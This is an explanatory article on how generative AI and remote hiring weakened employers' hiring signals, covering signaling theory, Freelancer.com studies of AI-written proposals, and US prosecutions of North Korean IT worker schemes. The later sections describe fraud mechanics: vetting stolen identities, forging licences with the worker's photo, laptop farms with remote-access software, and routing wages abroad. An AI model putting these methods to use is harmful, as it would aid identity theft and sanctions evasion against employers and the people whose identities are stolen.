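# AI-Assisted Candidate Fraud and the Weakening of Remote Hiring Signals

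## How employers tell candidates apart, and what remote hiring changed

Candidate fraud is deception by a job applicant, or someone acting for them, about who the applicant is, what they can do, or who will do the work. People padded their CVs, invented degrees and sent friends to sit exams long before computers existed. Candidate fraud took new forms in the 2020s because employers began to fill many jobs without ever meeting the people they hired, and because generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) made fluent letters, plausible test answers and altered faces easy to produce. Known cases range from freelancers who use language models to write their applications to North Korean IT workers who hold American jobs under other people's names.

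Many effects of these changes involve no fraud. A candidate who has a chatbot draft a cover letter usually breaks no rule, but cover letters are now less useful to employers because a careless applicant can send one as good as a careful applicant's.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Before hiring someone, an employer cannot see how well they will work. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because jobs take time to learn and the employer commits to a wage before it knows how productive the worker will be. If employers could not tell applicants apart, they would have to offer everyone the wage that an average applicant is worth. Applicants who were worth more, and could get more elsewhere, would drop out, which would lower the average and then the wage. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001), the background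 paper to the Nobel prize that Spence shared, describes a possible end result, a labour market in which only low-productivity workers find jobs, at low pay.

Employers mostly avoid this outcome because they can observe a good deal about an applicant. A signal is something an employer can observe about a candidate and uses to infer what it cannot observe. Spence used the word only for things that applicants can change, such as their education, and called fixed attributes, such as age or a past criminal record, "indices". That distinction is weaker than it was in 1973. An applicant whom the employer knows only through files and video calls can use someone else's documents to claim a different age and record far more easily than one who comes to the office.

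The simplest thing an applicant can do is claim to be good at the job. Economists call such claims cheap talk because they affect the outcome only through the listener's response. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show that an employer should sometimes believe them. In their example, a firm called Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to put an applicant, Sally, in whichever suits her. If a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so Rayco can ask her.

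Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim. Rayco thinks she is equally likely to be able or less able. In Farrell and Rabin's example, it gains 1 by giving an able Sally the demanding job, 3 by giving a less able Sally the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. Its best choice is always to give her the undemanding job, for an average gain of 1.5 rather than 0.5. An able Sally therefore misses out on the better-paid job because she cannot make her true claim credible.

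Most applicants for a good job are in that position, and they need a costly signal, which is informative because weak candidates find it harder to produce than strong ones do. The cost can be time, effort or tedium as well as money. Spence's main example was education. To isolate the signaling effect, he assumed that education did not make people better at the job. It could still help employers tell candidates apart if weaker candidates found it harder to get.

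Write R for the reward of passing as a strong candidate, S for what the signal costs a strong candidate, and W for what it costs a weak one. Each sends the signal only if the reward is greater than the cost. The signal therefore separates them when

S < R < W.

Suppose a reward is worth 10 units of effort, and a carefully tailored application takes a strong candidate 6 units and a weak one 12. The strong candidate would gain 4 units by sending the application, and the weak one would lose 2, so only the strong candidate sends it. An employer who receives such an application can infer that a strong candidate sent it, even if the contents are dull.

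Suppose AI cuts the costs to 1 for the strong candidate and 2 for the weak one. Both now send the application, and the employer is back to guessing at the average. It can restore the sorting by asking for more. If it asks for n times as much work, and costs rise in proportion, the condition becomes

nS < R < nW,

which at these costs holds for any n between 5 and 10. Asking for six times as much brings the costs back to 6 and 12, exactly where they started. The strong candidate then produces six times the output and is still only 4 ahead, so the cheaper tool has done nothing for anyone who deserved the job.

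If AI instead does practically all the work, so that the application takes each candidate 1 unit of effort, both apply when the employer asks for less than ten times as much work, and neither applies when it asks for more. The employer therefore can't tell them apart by changing how much work it asks for.

The ratio between the two costs matters more here than their level. To keep the weak candidate out, the employer has to push the strong candidate's spending above R × S/W. When the weak candidate's cost is twice the strong one's, that is 5 out of a reward of 10. When it is only 1.2 times as high, the figure is more than 8, and as the two costs converge it approaches the whole reward. (Newer theory builds on this point: Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds that easier imitation can raise the output strong candidates must produce by enough to outweigh what AI saves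 them.)

The calculation also makes the remedy look better than it is, because someone at the firm has to read six times as much and the employer may not be free to choose n. Spence noticed that a signal available only in large increments may fail even when the costs differ in the right way. If each unit costs one candidate 1 and the other 2, both will meet a requirement of one unit and neither will meet a requirement of twelve, so an employer that can ask only for one or twelve cannot tell them apart.

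A hiring signal may persist even after it stops helping employers tell candidates apart. Spence described a stable state in which every applicant meets some prerequisite and the employer learns nothing from it. No applicant can skip it alone without looking worse than the rest. A compulsory cover letter could survive for years this way. Employers correct their beliefs only after they see how their hires turn out, and until then they keep rewarding the signal.

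AI's effect on the gap between strong and weak candidates has to be measured, and it can differ between groups of applicants. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then compared evaluators' judgements of the writers with their known experience. Access to ChatGPT raised evaluators' errors by 4–9% on average, but lowered them for writers from non-English-speaking countries, where the tool helped experts more than non-experts. The average loss is modest and far from the collapse in the example with equal costs. Results from an actual marketplace are worse. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that tailored applications on a freelance platform were informative before language models spread and much less so afterwards.

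### Identity, ability and continuity

In Spence's model, the employer is unsure only about a candidate's productivity. The model assumes that the person with the diploma earned it and that the same person will come to work. An employer that hires remotely cannot assume either, so it has to check both as well as judge productivity.

An identity check tests whether a candidate is the person named on the documents. A candidate can fail it even when everything else is in order, as when a competent programmer applies under a stolen name. Such a worker often depends on a facilitator, someone paid to lend a fraudulent worker an identity, address, bank account, face or in-person presence. Fraudulent candidates can also use deepfakes, which are video or audio altered or generated with AI to falsely present a person's face or voice.

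Tests and interviews are meant to show what a candidate can do, which proof of identity does not establish. A candidate with a genuine passport may be reading from an interview assistant, software that listens to or reads interview questions and shows the candidate AI-written answers. Ability has also become harder to define, because an employer has to decide whether it wants to know what a candidate can do with AI tools or without them. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that a programmer who lets AI do the practice and one who uses AI to practise better can produce the same assisted output while differing in the skill they have acquired. A sample of finished work may therefore not show what a candidate can do without the tools.

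Continuity means that the person who did well in the interview is the person who will do the job. Proxy interviewing, in which someone else takes the interview in the candidate's name, breaks it. The documents may be real and the interview answers excellent, but the person who starts work has not shown the employer that they can do the job.

A firm can do well on two of these and still hire a fraud. They also need different remedies, since a better passport scanner, for example, won't detect an interview assistant. Every remedy risks false positives, in which the employer wrongly flags an honest candidate as a fraud. Someone with a poor connection, an unusual accent or a habit of looking away from the camera while thinking can appear to be cheating.

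### The steps of a remote hire

Screening is the steps an employer takes to sort candidates, such as tests, interviews and document checks. (Economists use the word more narrowly, for when the uninformed side offers a choice and learns from what people pick. The Academy's paper gives the example of insurers who offer a lower premium with a higher deductible.) A typical remote process for an office or software job has about six steps, which differ in how much evidence they give the employer on each of the three questions.

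Hiring starts with an application, which contains a CV and perhaps a cover letter and a link to past work. These help the employer judge the candidate's ability. Employers usually don't check that the candidate is the person named on the application until much later.

A recruiter then calls briefly, by phone or video, to learn whether the candidate can talk sensibly about the CV and to settle practical matters such as start date and working hours. Unverified answers about hours are fairly reliable, because a candidate who lies about them ends up with a job that does not fit, but unverified claims about ability are not. The recruiter also comes away with a memory of the candidate's voice, and sometimes face, which could later help someone check that the same person appears at each stage.

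The next step is a remote test, such as a coding exercise or a written task, that the candidate completes at home. It is meant to provide the strongest evidence of ability in the hiring process. But without supervision, the employer cannot see who or what produced the answers, so a good score shows only that some person or program could solve the problems.

The candidate then has video interviews, often several, with the future manager and colleagues. These are a costly signal in Spence's sense as long as the candidate has to think unaided, because weak candidates find it much harder than strong ones to answer follow-up questions live. They also let people who will work with the new hire see the candidate's face. Of the steps so far, video interviews provide the most evidence on all three questions, so a fraudster has the most to gain by defeating them.

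After the interviews, and often after an offer, the employer orders a background check and inspects identity documents. A background check covers the past employers, degrees and criminal convictions attached to a name, so an impostor using the name of a real person with a clean history will pass. The US government's E-Verify system has a similar limit. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, it compares the details on a new employee's form with federal immigration and social security records. A match shows that the details are genuine, but someone still has to compare the employee's face with a photograph to check that the details belong to that employee. This is commonly done by an HR officer who took no part in the interviews.

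Finally, the employer ships a laptop. The delivery confirms that someone at the address accepted a parcel, and later logins confirm that someone has the password, but neither shows where the person logging in is. This makes it possible to run a laptop farm, a home or office where someone keeps employers' laptops switched on so that workers elsewhere can use them remotely.

None of the six steps is designed to check continuity. Offices didn't need such a step, because the manager who had interviewed a candidate in person saw the same person arrive for work a few weeks later and would have noticed a stranger. Remote hiring kept most of the formal steps but lost this informal check, and the loss was easy to miss because no one had ever listed it as a step.

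### How the steps moved online

Some firms hired remotely before 2020, but the pandemic made it ordinary within weeks. On 17 March 2020, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2020) surveyed 800 human-resources executives worldwide and found that 88% of their organisations had encouraged or required employees to work from home and 97% had cancelled work travel. In a separate poll of 334 HR leaders on 13 April, Gartner (2020) found that 86% of organisations were using new virtual technology to interview candidates. The shift towards remote interviewing is hardly in doubt, though these were quick polls that counted organisations using video at all, not the share of interviews held on it.

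Maurer (2020), in *Job Interviews Go Virtual in Response to COVID-19*, reported that Amazon had cancelled most in-person interviews and set up online portals where candidates could talk to recruiters, complete documents and be interviewed. One recruiter told Maurer that her firm, which normally followed a phone screen with in-person interviews and presentations, now held those by video and advised its clients to do the same. The chief people officer of iCIMS, a company that sells recruitment software, argued that interviewers could still read facial expressions and engagement on a screen: "You don't need to shake someone's hand to hire them." Her argument is about judging ability and rapport, and it assumes that the face on the screen belongs to the candidate.

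The rules for checking identity documents took longer to settle because they are set by law. US employers must record on a government form, the I-9, that they have verified each new employee's identity and right to work (Federal Register, 2023). Before the pandemic, they had to physically examine the documents in the employee's presence. The Department of Homeland Security then let them inspect documents by video call, fax or email (EY, 2023). This exception lasted from 20 March 2020 to 31 July 2023, according to NAFSA, an association for international education.

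The next day, a lasting alternative replaced it for employers in good standing with E-Verify. The employer examines copies of the documents, front and back, then checks them again on a live video call with the new hire. This is stricter than accepting a fax, and the call at least lets the employer compare the new hire's face with the photograph. Employers who had not been enrolled in E-Verify when they accepted documents remotely had until 30 August 2023 to examine them in person. Those who stayed out of E-Verify still had to examine new employees' documents in person, themselves or through a representative.

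## Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The best measurements of a hiring signal losing its value come from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers hire people they never meet to do small jobs such as building a website or fixing code. The company stores every application, click and hire. Galdin and Silbert, economists at Dartmouth College and Princeton University, began studying its records in January 2022, about ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they could compare the market before and after the release.

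On Freelancer.com, an employer posts a short job description and a price range. Workers who want the job bid a price and write a proposal, which serves as a short cover letter. A posting draws around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Galdin in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications*. The platform ranks applicants mostly by their past record on the site and does not consider the bid or the proposal. The employer looks through the list, perhaps messages a few people, and hires one applicant or nobody. After a hire, the employer and the worker rate each other.

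In April 2023, Freelancer.com added the AI Bid Writer, which writes a complete proposal from the job description and the worker's profile in one click. The worker can edit the proposal or send it as is. Only the more expensive membership plans, starting at about $9 a month, included the tool, and employers cannot see who used it.

### Scoring the proposals

Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs that employers posted between January 2021 and July 2024, all with budgets of $30 to $250. To measure how closely proposals fit their jobs, they had Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick compare them with the job descriptions on nine questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. They scored all the proposals from before ChatGPT's release and about two-fifths of the later ones.

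Five of the questions are about tailoring: whether the worker has read the details, avoids boilerplate, understands the goal of the task, understands its difficulty and shows initiative. The other four are about general quality, such as relevant experience and clear English. Tailoring counts double, and the total runs from 0 to 18:

score = 18/28 × (2 × tailoring points + general points).

A stock letter can look tailored by luck, so the researchers gave no tailoring points to any proposal that was more than 96% identical to another by the same worker. They also checked a small sample by hand and found that the model's scores differed from a human reader's by no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

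The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker first opening the job page and sending the application. This measure is rough because it counts interruptions, such as phone calls, as effort, and it gave usable times for only about 70% of applications. Even before ChatGPT, the average worker spent a minute and a half in total reading the post and writing the proposal, so the signal was small to begin with.

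### Before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert estimated how employers chose among the applicants they had probably looked at, holding constant the bid, the worker's record, the speed of the response and the country. Before ChatGPT, each extra point on the score helped an applicant about as much as lowering the bid by $9. Scoring one standard deviation higher (about 3 points) helped as much as bidding $26 less, a large difference on jobs where the average bid was about $149.

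Employers had reason to value a good proposal. When a worker spent longer than usual on a proposal, it tended to score higher, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Controlling for time spent reduced the score's link with five-star work by about 41%. A good proposal was therefore informative largely because it showed that the worker had put effort into applying for that particular job, and workers who did so tended to put effort into the job itself. Spence's condition seems to have held even for a signal that took about ninety seconds to produce.

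The table compares the two periods. The last four rows compare the time before ChatGPT with the months after 26 March 2024, when the market had had time to adjust.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average length of a proposal | 89 words | 111 words |
| Average time spent | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average score (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a one standard deviation better proposal, as a cut in the bid | $25.67 | $14.85 |
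| Rise in the chance of five-star completion per extra point of score | 1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

AI widened the spread of tailoring scores, because applications that used the site's tool averaged 11.9 while many others stayed low. Employers could still see which proposals were better tailored, but they had less reason to care. The value of an extra point fell by about two-thirds, from the equivalent of a $9 lower bid to that of a $3 lower bid. The fall per standard deviation is smaller, at 42%, only because the standard deviation had grown.

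The last row of the table relies on 1,659 hires, against 8,185 in the earlier period, but the estimate is close enough to zero to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. Time spent on a proposal still predicted good work after ChatGPT's release, but employers cannot observe that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal. Among proposals that workers wrote with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

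Employers' response to better proposals began to weaken soon after ChatGPT's release and weakened further once the site had its own AI tool. Workers used that tool for only 14% of the later applications, and Galdin and Silbert could not observe how many others pasted the job description into ChatGPT. AI may also have contributed to the doubling of applications per job, though Galdin and Silbert do not separate its effect from other growth on the site. Applications that take little effort also suit people who apply in bulk under false names, and an employer cannot tell them from genuine applicants by reading the letters.

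### A simulated market without the signal

These findings don't show that employers hired worse workers. The company's records don't include workers' ability, and AI changed other things after 2022, including how fast people can code and which jobs are worth outsourcing. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removed the signal from the model.

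In the model, each applicant has a cost c, the lowest payment she would accept for the job, and an ability a. She chooses a bid b and an amount of effort e to put into the proposal. Her expected gain is

P(b, e) × (b − c) − e² / (2 × exp(a)),

where P is her chance of getting the job. The last term is the cost of writing, which is lower for abler workers. The employer sees a score that rises with effort but includes some random noise, infers the worker's likely ability from it, and weighs that against the bid.

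Researchers can estimate P, the chance of winning a job, from the hiring records and then infer workers' costs from their bids. Suppose a worker bids $140 and has a 4% chance of getting the job, and each extra dollar on her bid would cut that chance by 0.04 percentage points. If she has chosen her bid well, the average gain from asking for one more dollar (4 cents) must equal the average loss from winning less often, which is 0.0004 × (b − c), where b is her bid and c is her cost. So b − c is $100, and her cost is $40.

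Suppose that when she stops writing, more effort would raise her chance by one percentage point a minute. That increase is worth $1 a minute to her, so writing must by then cost her $1 a minute. If she stops after two minutes and another worker with the same odds and the same profit at stake stops after thirty seconds, the model's estimate of the cost of writing is four times as high for the second worker, and its estimate of her ability is lower.

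"Ability" in this model therefore means how easily someone produces a good proposal, so a superb programmer who hates writing proposals would look weak. The case for treating this as ability to do the job depends on the earlier findings that employers paid for tailoring and that effort predicted five-star work.

By these estimates, scores were a fairly good guide to ability (a correlation of 0.55). Employers had little else to go on, because a worker's record, country and speed of response together explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to have higher costs (a correlation of 0.19), presumably because they had better alternatives.

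The simulation removed the proposals, so workers competed on their bids and employers judged each applicant by the average ability of people with a similar record, country and response time. Employers then hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and the average winning bid fell by 5%, from $108 to $103. Because the simulation removes the signal entirely, these figures do not measure what happened on Freelancer.com after ChatGPT.

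Able workers lose out in the simulation because employers can no longer identify them and because competition shifts towards price, where their higher costs put them at a disadvantage. Workers who are both very able and expensive do worst and are hired 24% less often. Employers end up about as well off as before, since they pay less for the weaker workers they hire. Workers as a group lose 4% of their gains from the market, and the total gain to both sides falls by only 1%.

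The real market never went that far, because employers still gave some weight to proposals in 2024. The price evidence is mixed. The average winning bid was about 5% lower after ChatGPT than before, which matches the simulation, but that figure also reflects everything else that changed in those years. The lowest bidder won 16% of awarded jobs after ChatGPT, down from 24%. If employers had fallen back on price, one would expect that share to rise, although with twice as many bidders the lowest one has more rivals.

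### The arrival of the AI Bid Writer

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform without simulation. Their data covers 5.8 million applications to 114,000 jobs in internet marketing and PHP (a programming language for websites), from three months before the AI Bid Writer appeared to five months after. They measured tailoring by how much a letter repeated the distinctive words of the job description, giving little weight to common words.

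The company had not announced the tool in advance and gave it only to some members, which made it possible to compare workers who got it with workers who did not. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers who had previously sent the most generic letters improved most, which narrowed the gap between careful and careless applicants.

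OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the original ChatGPT, a month before the tool appeared. The comparison therefore assumes GPT-4's effect on the two groups had settled by then. The tailoring result holds under fairly large departures from that assumption, but the 5% rise in callbacks for workers with access does not, and the authors call that rise suggestive.

A callback on this site is a private message from the employer, roughly equivalent to an interview invitation. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The drop came in the first month and lasted. Employers who had already hired on the site cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, and those with no recent hire cut it by a little over a quarter.

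Employers also discounted letters written without the tool. The link between these letters and callbacks weakened by 36%, compared with 70% for letters from the tool. Some of the letters written without it no doubt came from ChatGPT. But employers had no way to identify the letters that workers wrote themselves, so they would have discounted those too.

Employers relied on past reviews instead of the letters, and the weight of a worker's reputation score in callbacks rose by 22%. This helps established workers and hurts people with no record, who had few ways to stand out other than a careful letter. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the share of applications from workers who had never been hired on the site also rose, from 13% to 21%. Galdin suggests in the Tuck School of Business article that an employer could hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. This could let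 newcomers show what they can do, though it would take some of the employer's time and money.

The 52% fall was in an effect that was already small. Even before the tool, tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks that other factors left unexplained, so most of what decided any one callback was unrelated to tailoring. Small advantages still matter on a site where the average application has a 0.6% chance of success, and a letter one standard deviation more tailored had raised that chance by about a sixth.

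Despite these shifts in what employers looked at, Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. Workers' bids and the winning bids also stayed the same.

### Why the two results can both hold

In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, able workers lose jobs and wages fall, while Cui and colleagues found little change in the market. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what they measured. Cui and colleagues counted how many jobs were filled, and even in the simulation the share filled falls only from 40.9% to 40.2%. The large simulated effects are on who gets the work. Cui and colleagues had no measure of ability, so they could have missed a shift from abler to weaker workers. Their closest measure, job completion, does not separate excellent work from work that was just good enough to pay for.

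The two results on wages differ. The simulation removes the signal entirely and lets every worker adjust her bid in response. In the real market, employers still gave tailoring about half its former weight in callbacks, and they could also rely on reviews. Cui and colleagues observed only the first five months and call their findings on wages and matching preliminary. Their "before" period began in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already out and, according to Galdin and Silbert, employers had started to discount proposals, so some of the loss had probably already occurred.

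It seems well established that proposals lost much of their value, since the two teams reached the same answer using different measures of tailoring and different sets of jobs. The claim that more capable workers lost jobs as a result is plausible, but it is a prediction from a model. Checking it would require measuring the quality of delivered work across the whole market, before and after the change.

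### Pitches and letters outside the platform

Freelancer.com is an unusual labour market because jobs are short, employers may never speak to the workers they hire, and star ratings are public. Employers filling permanent posts have CVs and interviews instead of star ratings. Other studies have examined how AI affects written applications in settings closer to permanent hiring.

Cowgill and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised evaluators' errors by 4–9%. They ran their experiment in the spring and summer of 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators from Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. Each writer produced pitches in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none, first unaided and then using ChatGPT to improve the text. The researchers therefore knew who was bluffing. Evaluators with experience in the field each read eight pitches and estimated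 how likely each writer was to have worked in it. Unlike employers on Freelancer.com, the evaluators knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT.

Half the writers were experts. Evaluators put the chance that a writer was an expert at 45% on average, whether or not the writer had used ChatGPT, but they were worse at telling experts from non-experts when the writers had used it. For a costlier check, such as a background investigation, they offered about $2 more than the usual $37 when the writer had used ChatGPT.

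These evaluators were poor judges even of unaided pitches. The study measured error as the squared gap between the evaluator's estimate and the truth, so answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. The evaluators averaged 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, so on this measure they would have done better by ignoring the pitches. They did rank candidates slightly better than chance, giving a high probability to 36% of real experts and 32% of the others. If a short text by a stranger was weak evidence to start with, AI could not make screening much worse, which is a caveat to the 4–9% figure.

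The exception was writers from non-English-speaking countries, for whom errors fell. Cowgill and colleagues trace this to the covariance between a writer's expertise and how much ChatGPT improves the pitch, which is positive if experts gain more and negative if non-experts do. It was −0.034 for writers from English-speaking countries and +0.056 for the others. Their explanation is that someone who has spent years in a field knows its terms and can steer ChatGPT even with limited English, while a non-expert with limited English has little knowledge to steer it with. The improvement is clear on one of the study's two measures of accuracy but too small to be sure of on the other.

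Conventional employers still rely heavily on letters. *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker* ("AI makes applying easier but matching harder"), by Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues (2026), cites 2024 figures that 94% of Dutch firms use CVs to screen applicants and 80% use cover letters. The same four doctoral researchers at Tilburg University ran two field experiments on cover letters, reported in *Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues). They found that language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but that the better letters brought no more interview invitations. The improvement was mostly in the standardised parts of the letter, which recruiters care less about. The models also removed grammatical errors but made the text harder to read by using longer words.

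This looks milder than the collapse on Freelancer.com, perhaps partly because the tools did different things. The AI Bid Writer drew on the job description, so it produced the tailoring that employers had been rewarding. The applicants in Tilburg had ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time, which mainly polished the passages that vary least between letters. In SUFE's news item on the study, *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, Zaccaria says the results are probably a conservative estimate for that reason.

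When recruiters in the second Tilburg experiment learned which letters involved a language model, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. Zaccaria notes that the European Union is discussing compulsory disclosure of AI use in job applications, which would put recruiters in a similar position. In the experiment, however, the researchers supplied the information. Employers would have only the applicant's word, which is again easy to give, and every applicant would have a reason to claim to have written their own letter if employers valued such letters more.

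### When help with writing makes a candidate clearer

An older kind of writing software, which did not generate text, had a different effect. In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) ran an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market. A randomly chosen group got help from the software with the writing in their résumés. It suggested corrections to spelling and grammar, according to Blumberg in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. Employers hired the jobseekers who got this help 8% more often, and their wages were 10% higher, according to the journal version of the paper.

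Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that employers were disappointed with the candidates the software had helped. They should have been if good spelling were a signal of ability that weak candidates found hard to fake, because the software would then have helped those candidates pass as strong ones. Their explanation, in the 2023 working paper, is that clear writing does not itself signal ability but makes it easier for an employer to see. A good electrician whose résumé is hard to follow loses work because employers cannot tell what she has done, and correcting the prose lets them see it.

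The experiment cannot show how much of the 8% was taken from jobseekers who were competing for the same work without the software. Employers can also report dissatisfaction only with people they hired. Even so, if the software had been passing off weak workers as good ones on a large scale, there should be some sign of it in the ratings.

Galdin and Silbert included four questions about general quality in their score to test the rival explanation that employers simply liked clear, professional writing. If that were so, points on those questions should also have raised an applicant's chances. Before ChatGPT, employers paid a good deal for the tailoring points and nothing detectable for the general ones. Tools that tailor letters therefore affect the part of the application that served as a signal on Freelancer.com, while tools that only tidy up the English do not.

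The kind of document also matters. A worker can reuse a résumé across applications, and its value lies in facts that an employer can at least try to check. A tailored proposal contains few facts beyond those on the worker's profile. Much of what it added was evidence that she had read the job post and thought about it, and a generator can imitate that evidence even if she did neither. The gains for writers from non-English-speaking countries in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment are more like the résumé case, since the experts among them had real knowledge but trouble expressing it.

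Workers can also use an AI-written letter as a first draft, but Cui and colleagues found that they sent more than three-quarters of these letters within a minute of generating them. Stronger writers spent longer editing. Among letters by the same worker, about three more minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of getting the job, compared with an average chance of 0.44% for AI-assisted letters. Workers probably edit more when a job suits them, so the editing may not have caused the difference. Either way, employers still seemed to respond to something in those applications that one-click letters lacked.

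## Laptop farms and borrowed identities: the North Korean IT worker scheme

North Korean IT workers are often capable programmers, but unlike freelancers who send AI-written proposals under their own names, they get their jobs under someone else's. North Korea has sent thousands of them abroad, many to Chinese cities near its border, to take remote jobs with foreign companies. Sanctions shut the country out of the American market and financial system, so the workers hide where they come from. Much of their pay goes to the North Korean government, and US officials say it helps fund nuclear and missile programmes.

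Most of the public evidence comes from American court cases. The people convicted are usually facilitators, because the workers are out of reach in China, Russia or North Korea. The court records are good evidence of how the fraud works, since prosecutors had the laptops, bank records and messages, but they cover only the operations that investigators found, so they can't reliably show how common it is.

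### The Arizona laptop farm

Christina Chapman, of Litchfield Park, Arizona, ran one of the largest operations the US government has prosecuted. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped overseas workers get jobs at 309 US companies and two international ones, using 68 stolen identities. The employers included an aerospace manufacturer, a car maker and one of the five largest television networks.

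The employers sent laptops for their new staff to Chapman's home, where she kept them with notes recording the company and identity linked to each. She also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She forged payroll cheques, took wages into her own bank accounts and sent the money overseas. Agents searched the house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops.

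The scheme had been running for three years by then, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million* (2025). The workers earned more than $17.1 million, often in jobs they got through temporary staffing firms. Chapman and the others sent false information to the Department of Homeland Security more than 100 times. More than 70 Americans had tax liabilities for wages they never received.

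In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison. She also had to forfeit about $285,000 that was due to go to the North Koreans and pay $176,850, the amount prosecutors said she had made from the scheme, according to Fortune (2025). That second sum is about 1% of what the workers earned. Chapman told the FBI she did not know that North Korea was involved.

### One job from application to payday

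A second case, in New Jersey, shows how the workers got and kept individual jobs. Kejia Wang, a US citizen, managed the American side of another operation from 2021 to October 2024 and later pleaded guilty. The charging document, the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Kejia Wang* (2025), describes several jobs in detail, including one that a worker held in the name of a real American, "Thomas H."

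The group first checked the identity. In May 2021 an accomplice opened an account with an American online background-check service, and over the next two years the group used it to look up more than 700 people, including Thomas H., and confirm details such as their addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. Employers buy the same kind of search, so the group could choose names that were likely to pass their checks.

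In December 2022 a worker overseas applied as Thomas H. for a remote job at a Californian software firm. He claimed to be a US citizen living in California and sent copies of a forged driver's licence and a forged social security card. The group's forgeries combined a real American's details with the worker's photograph, so the face on the licence would have matched the face an interviewer saw on a video call.

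The firm hired him as a full-time software engineer in January 2023. He signed the I-9 form, swearing that he was a citizen and lived in California. The pandemic exception for remote document checks was still in force.

He then asked the firm to send his laptop to New Jersey, to Kejia Wang's home. Wang had it passed to another facilitator, Zhenxing Wang, who logged in with a password that Kejia Wang had given him and installed software for remote access. The worker could now use the laptop from abroad while it sat in an American house on an American internet connection. (In other cases facilitators attached a device that lets someone operate a computer from a distance.)

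The firm paid his salary into what appeared to be an ordinary US bank account, but it was linked to a money transfer service account in the name of a person living in Taiwan. The firm paid in $198,849.73 between January 2023 and May 2024.

Other employers paid companies that Kejia Wang had set up to look like software businesses. One of them, Tony WKJ, took in about $1.6 million from employers in a little over two years and sent about $880,000 of it to accounts in Dubai and Shenyang, China. In September 2023 an employee of a payment company emailed Wang to ask about a deposit in the name of "Wandee C." Wang replied that Wandee C. was an engineer whom Tony WKJ had hired and outsourced to a client, but the company had no employees.

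A worker used Wandee C.'s identity to get a job at a Massachusetts media company, which dismissed him in September 2022. A year later, someone was earning wages elsewhere under the same name. The group also used "Lan Duc N." twice, first at a semiconductor distributor and then at a defence contractor. When a company fires a false worker, the next employer has no obvious way to find out.

### Clues that employers missed

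In all four jobs the document describes in detail, the new employee claimed to live in California and had his laptop sent to New Jersey. The FBI advises employers to send equipment only to the address on an employee's identity documents, or to ask for proof of any other address. That rule would have obstructed all four shipments. But a forger who knows the rule can print the facilitator's address on the licence, so the rule mainly catches careless fraudsters. It would also flag honest people who move house between the offer and the first day.

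Between June 2022 and June 2024, couriers and the postal service made 117 deliveries of laptops and other items to Kejia Wang's home, addressed to dozens of different people. These deliveries were some of the best evidence of the scheme, but each employer knew only about its own parcels.

Staffing firms make the scheme harder to detect because one company checks the worker and another gives the worker access to its systems. Erick Ntekereze Prince, a facilitator in another case, used his firm, Taggcar, to supply "certified" IT workers to American companies while knowing that the workers were abroad and using false identities.

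In April 2026 a judge sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, their group used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies and generated more than $5 million for North Korea.

### The price of an American address

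Facilitators earn relatively little. Kejia Wang paid one person who kept laptops for him $18,715 in 22 transfers over about a year, and paid a second person $36,457 in 19 transfers, with notes such as "September CA laptops". The six American facilitators in the New Jersey case received nearly $700,000 in total, about 14% of what the workers earned. Matthew Knoot, who kept laptops at his homes in Nashville, received $15,100, about 6% of the wages paid in his case.

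By Spence's condition, an American address, bank account and set of documents are a poor signal at these prices, because an impostor could get them for 1% to 14% of the wages and keep most of the reward. Facilitators also risk prison, but perhaps their prices stay low because some don't know whom they are helping. The FBI warned in May 2024 that both "witting and unwitting" Americans were taking part.

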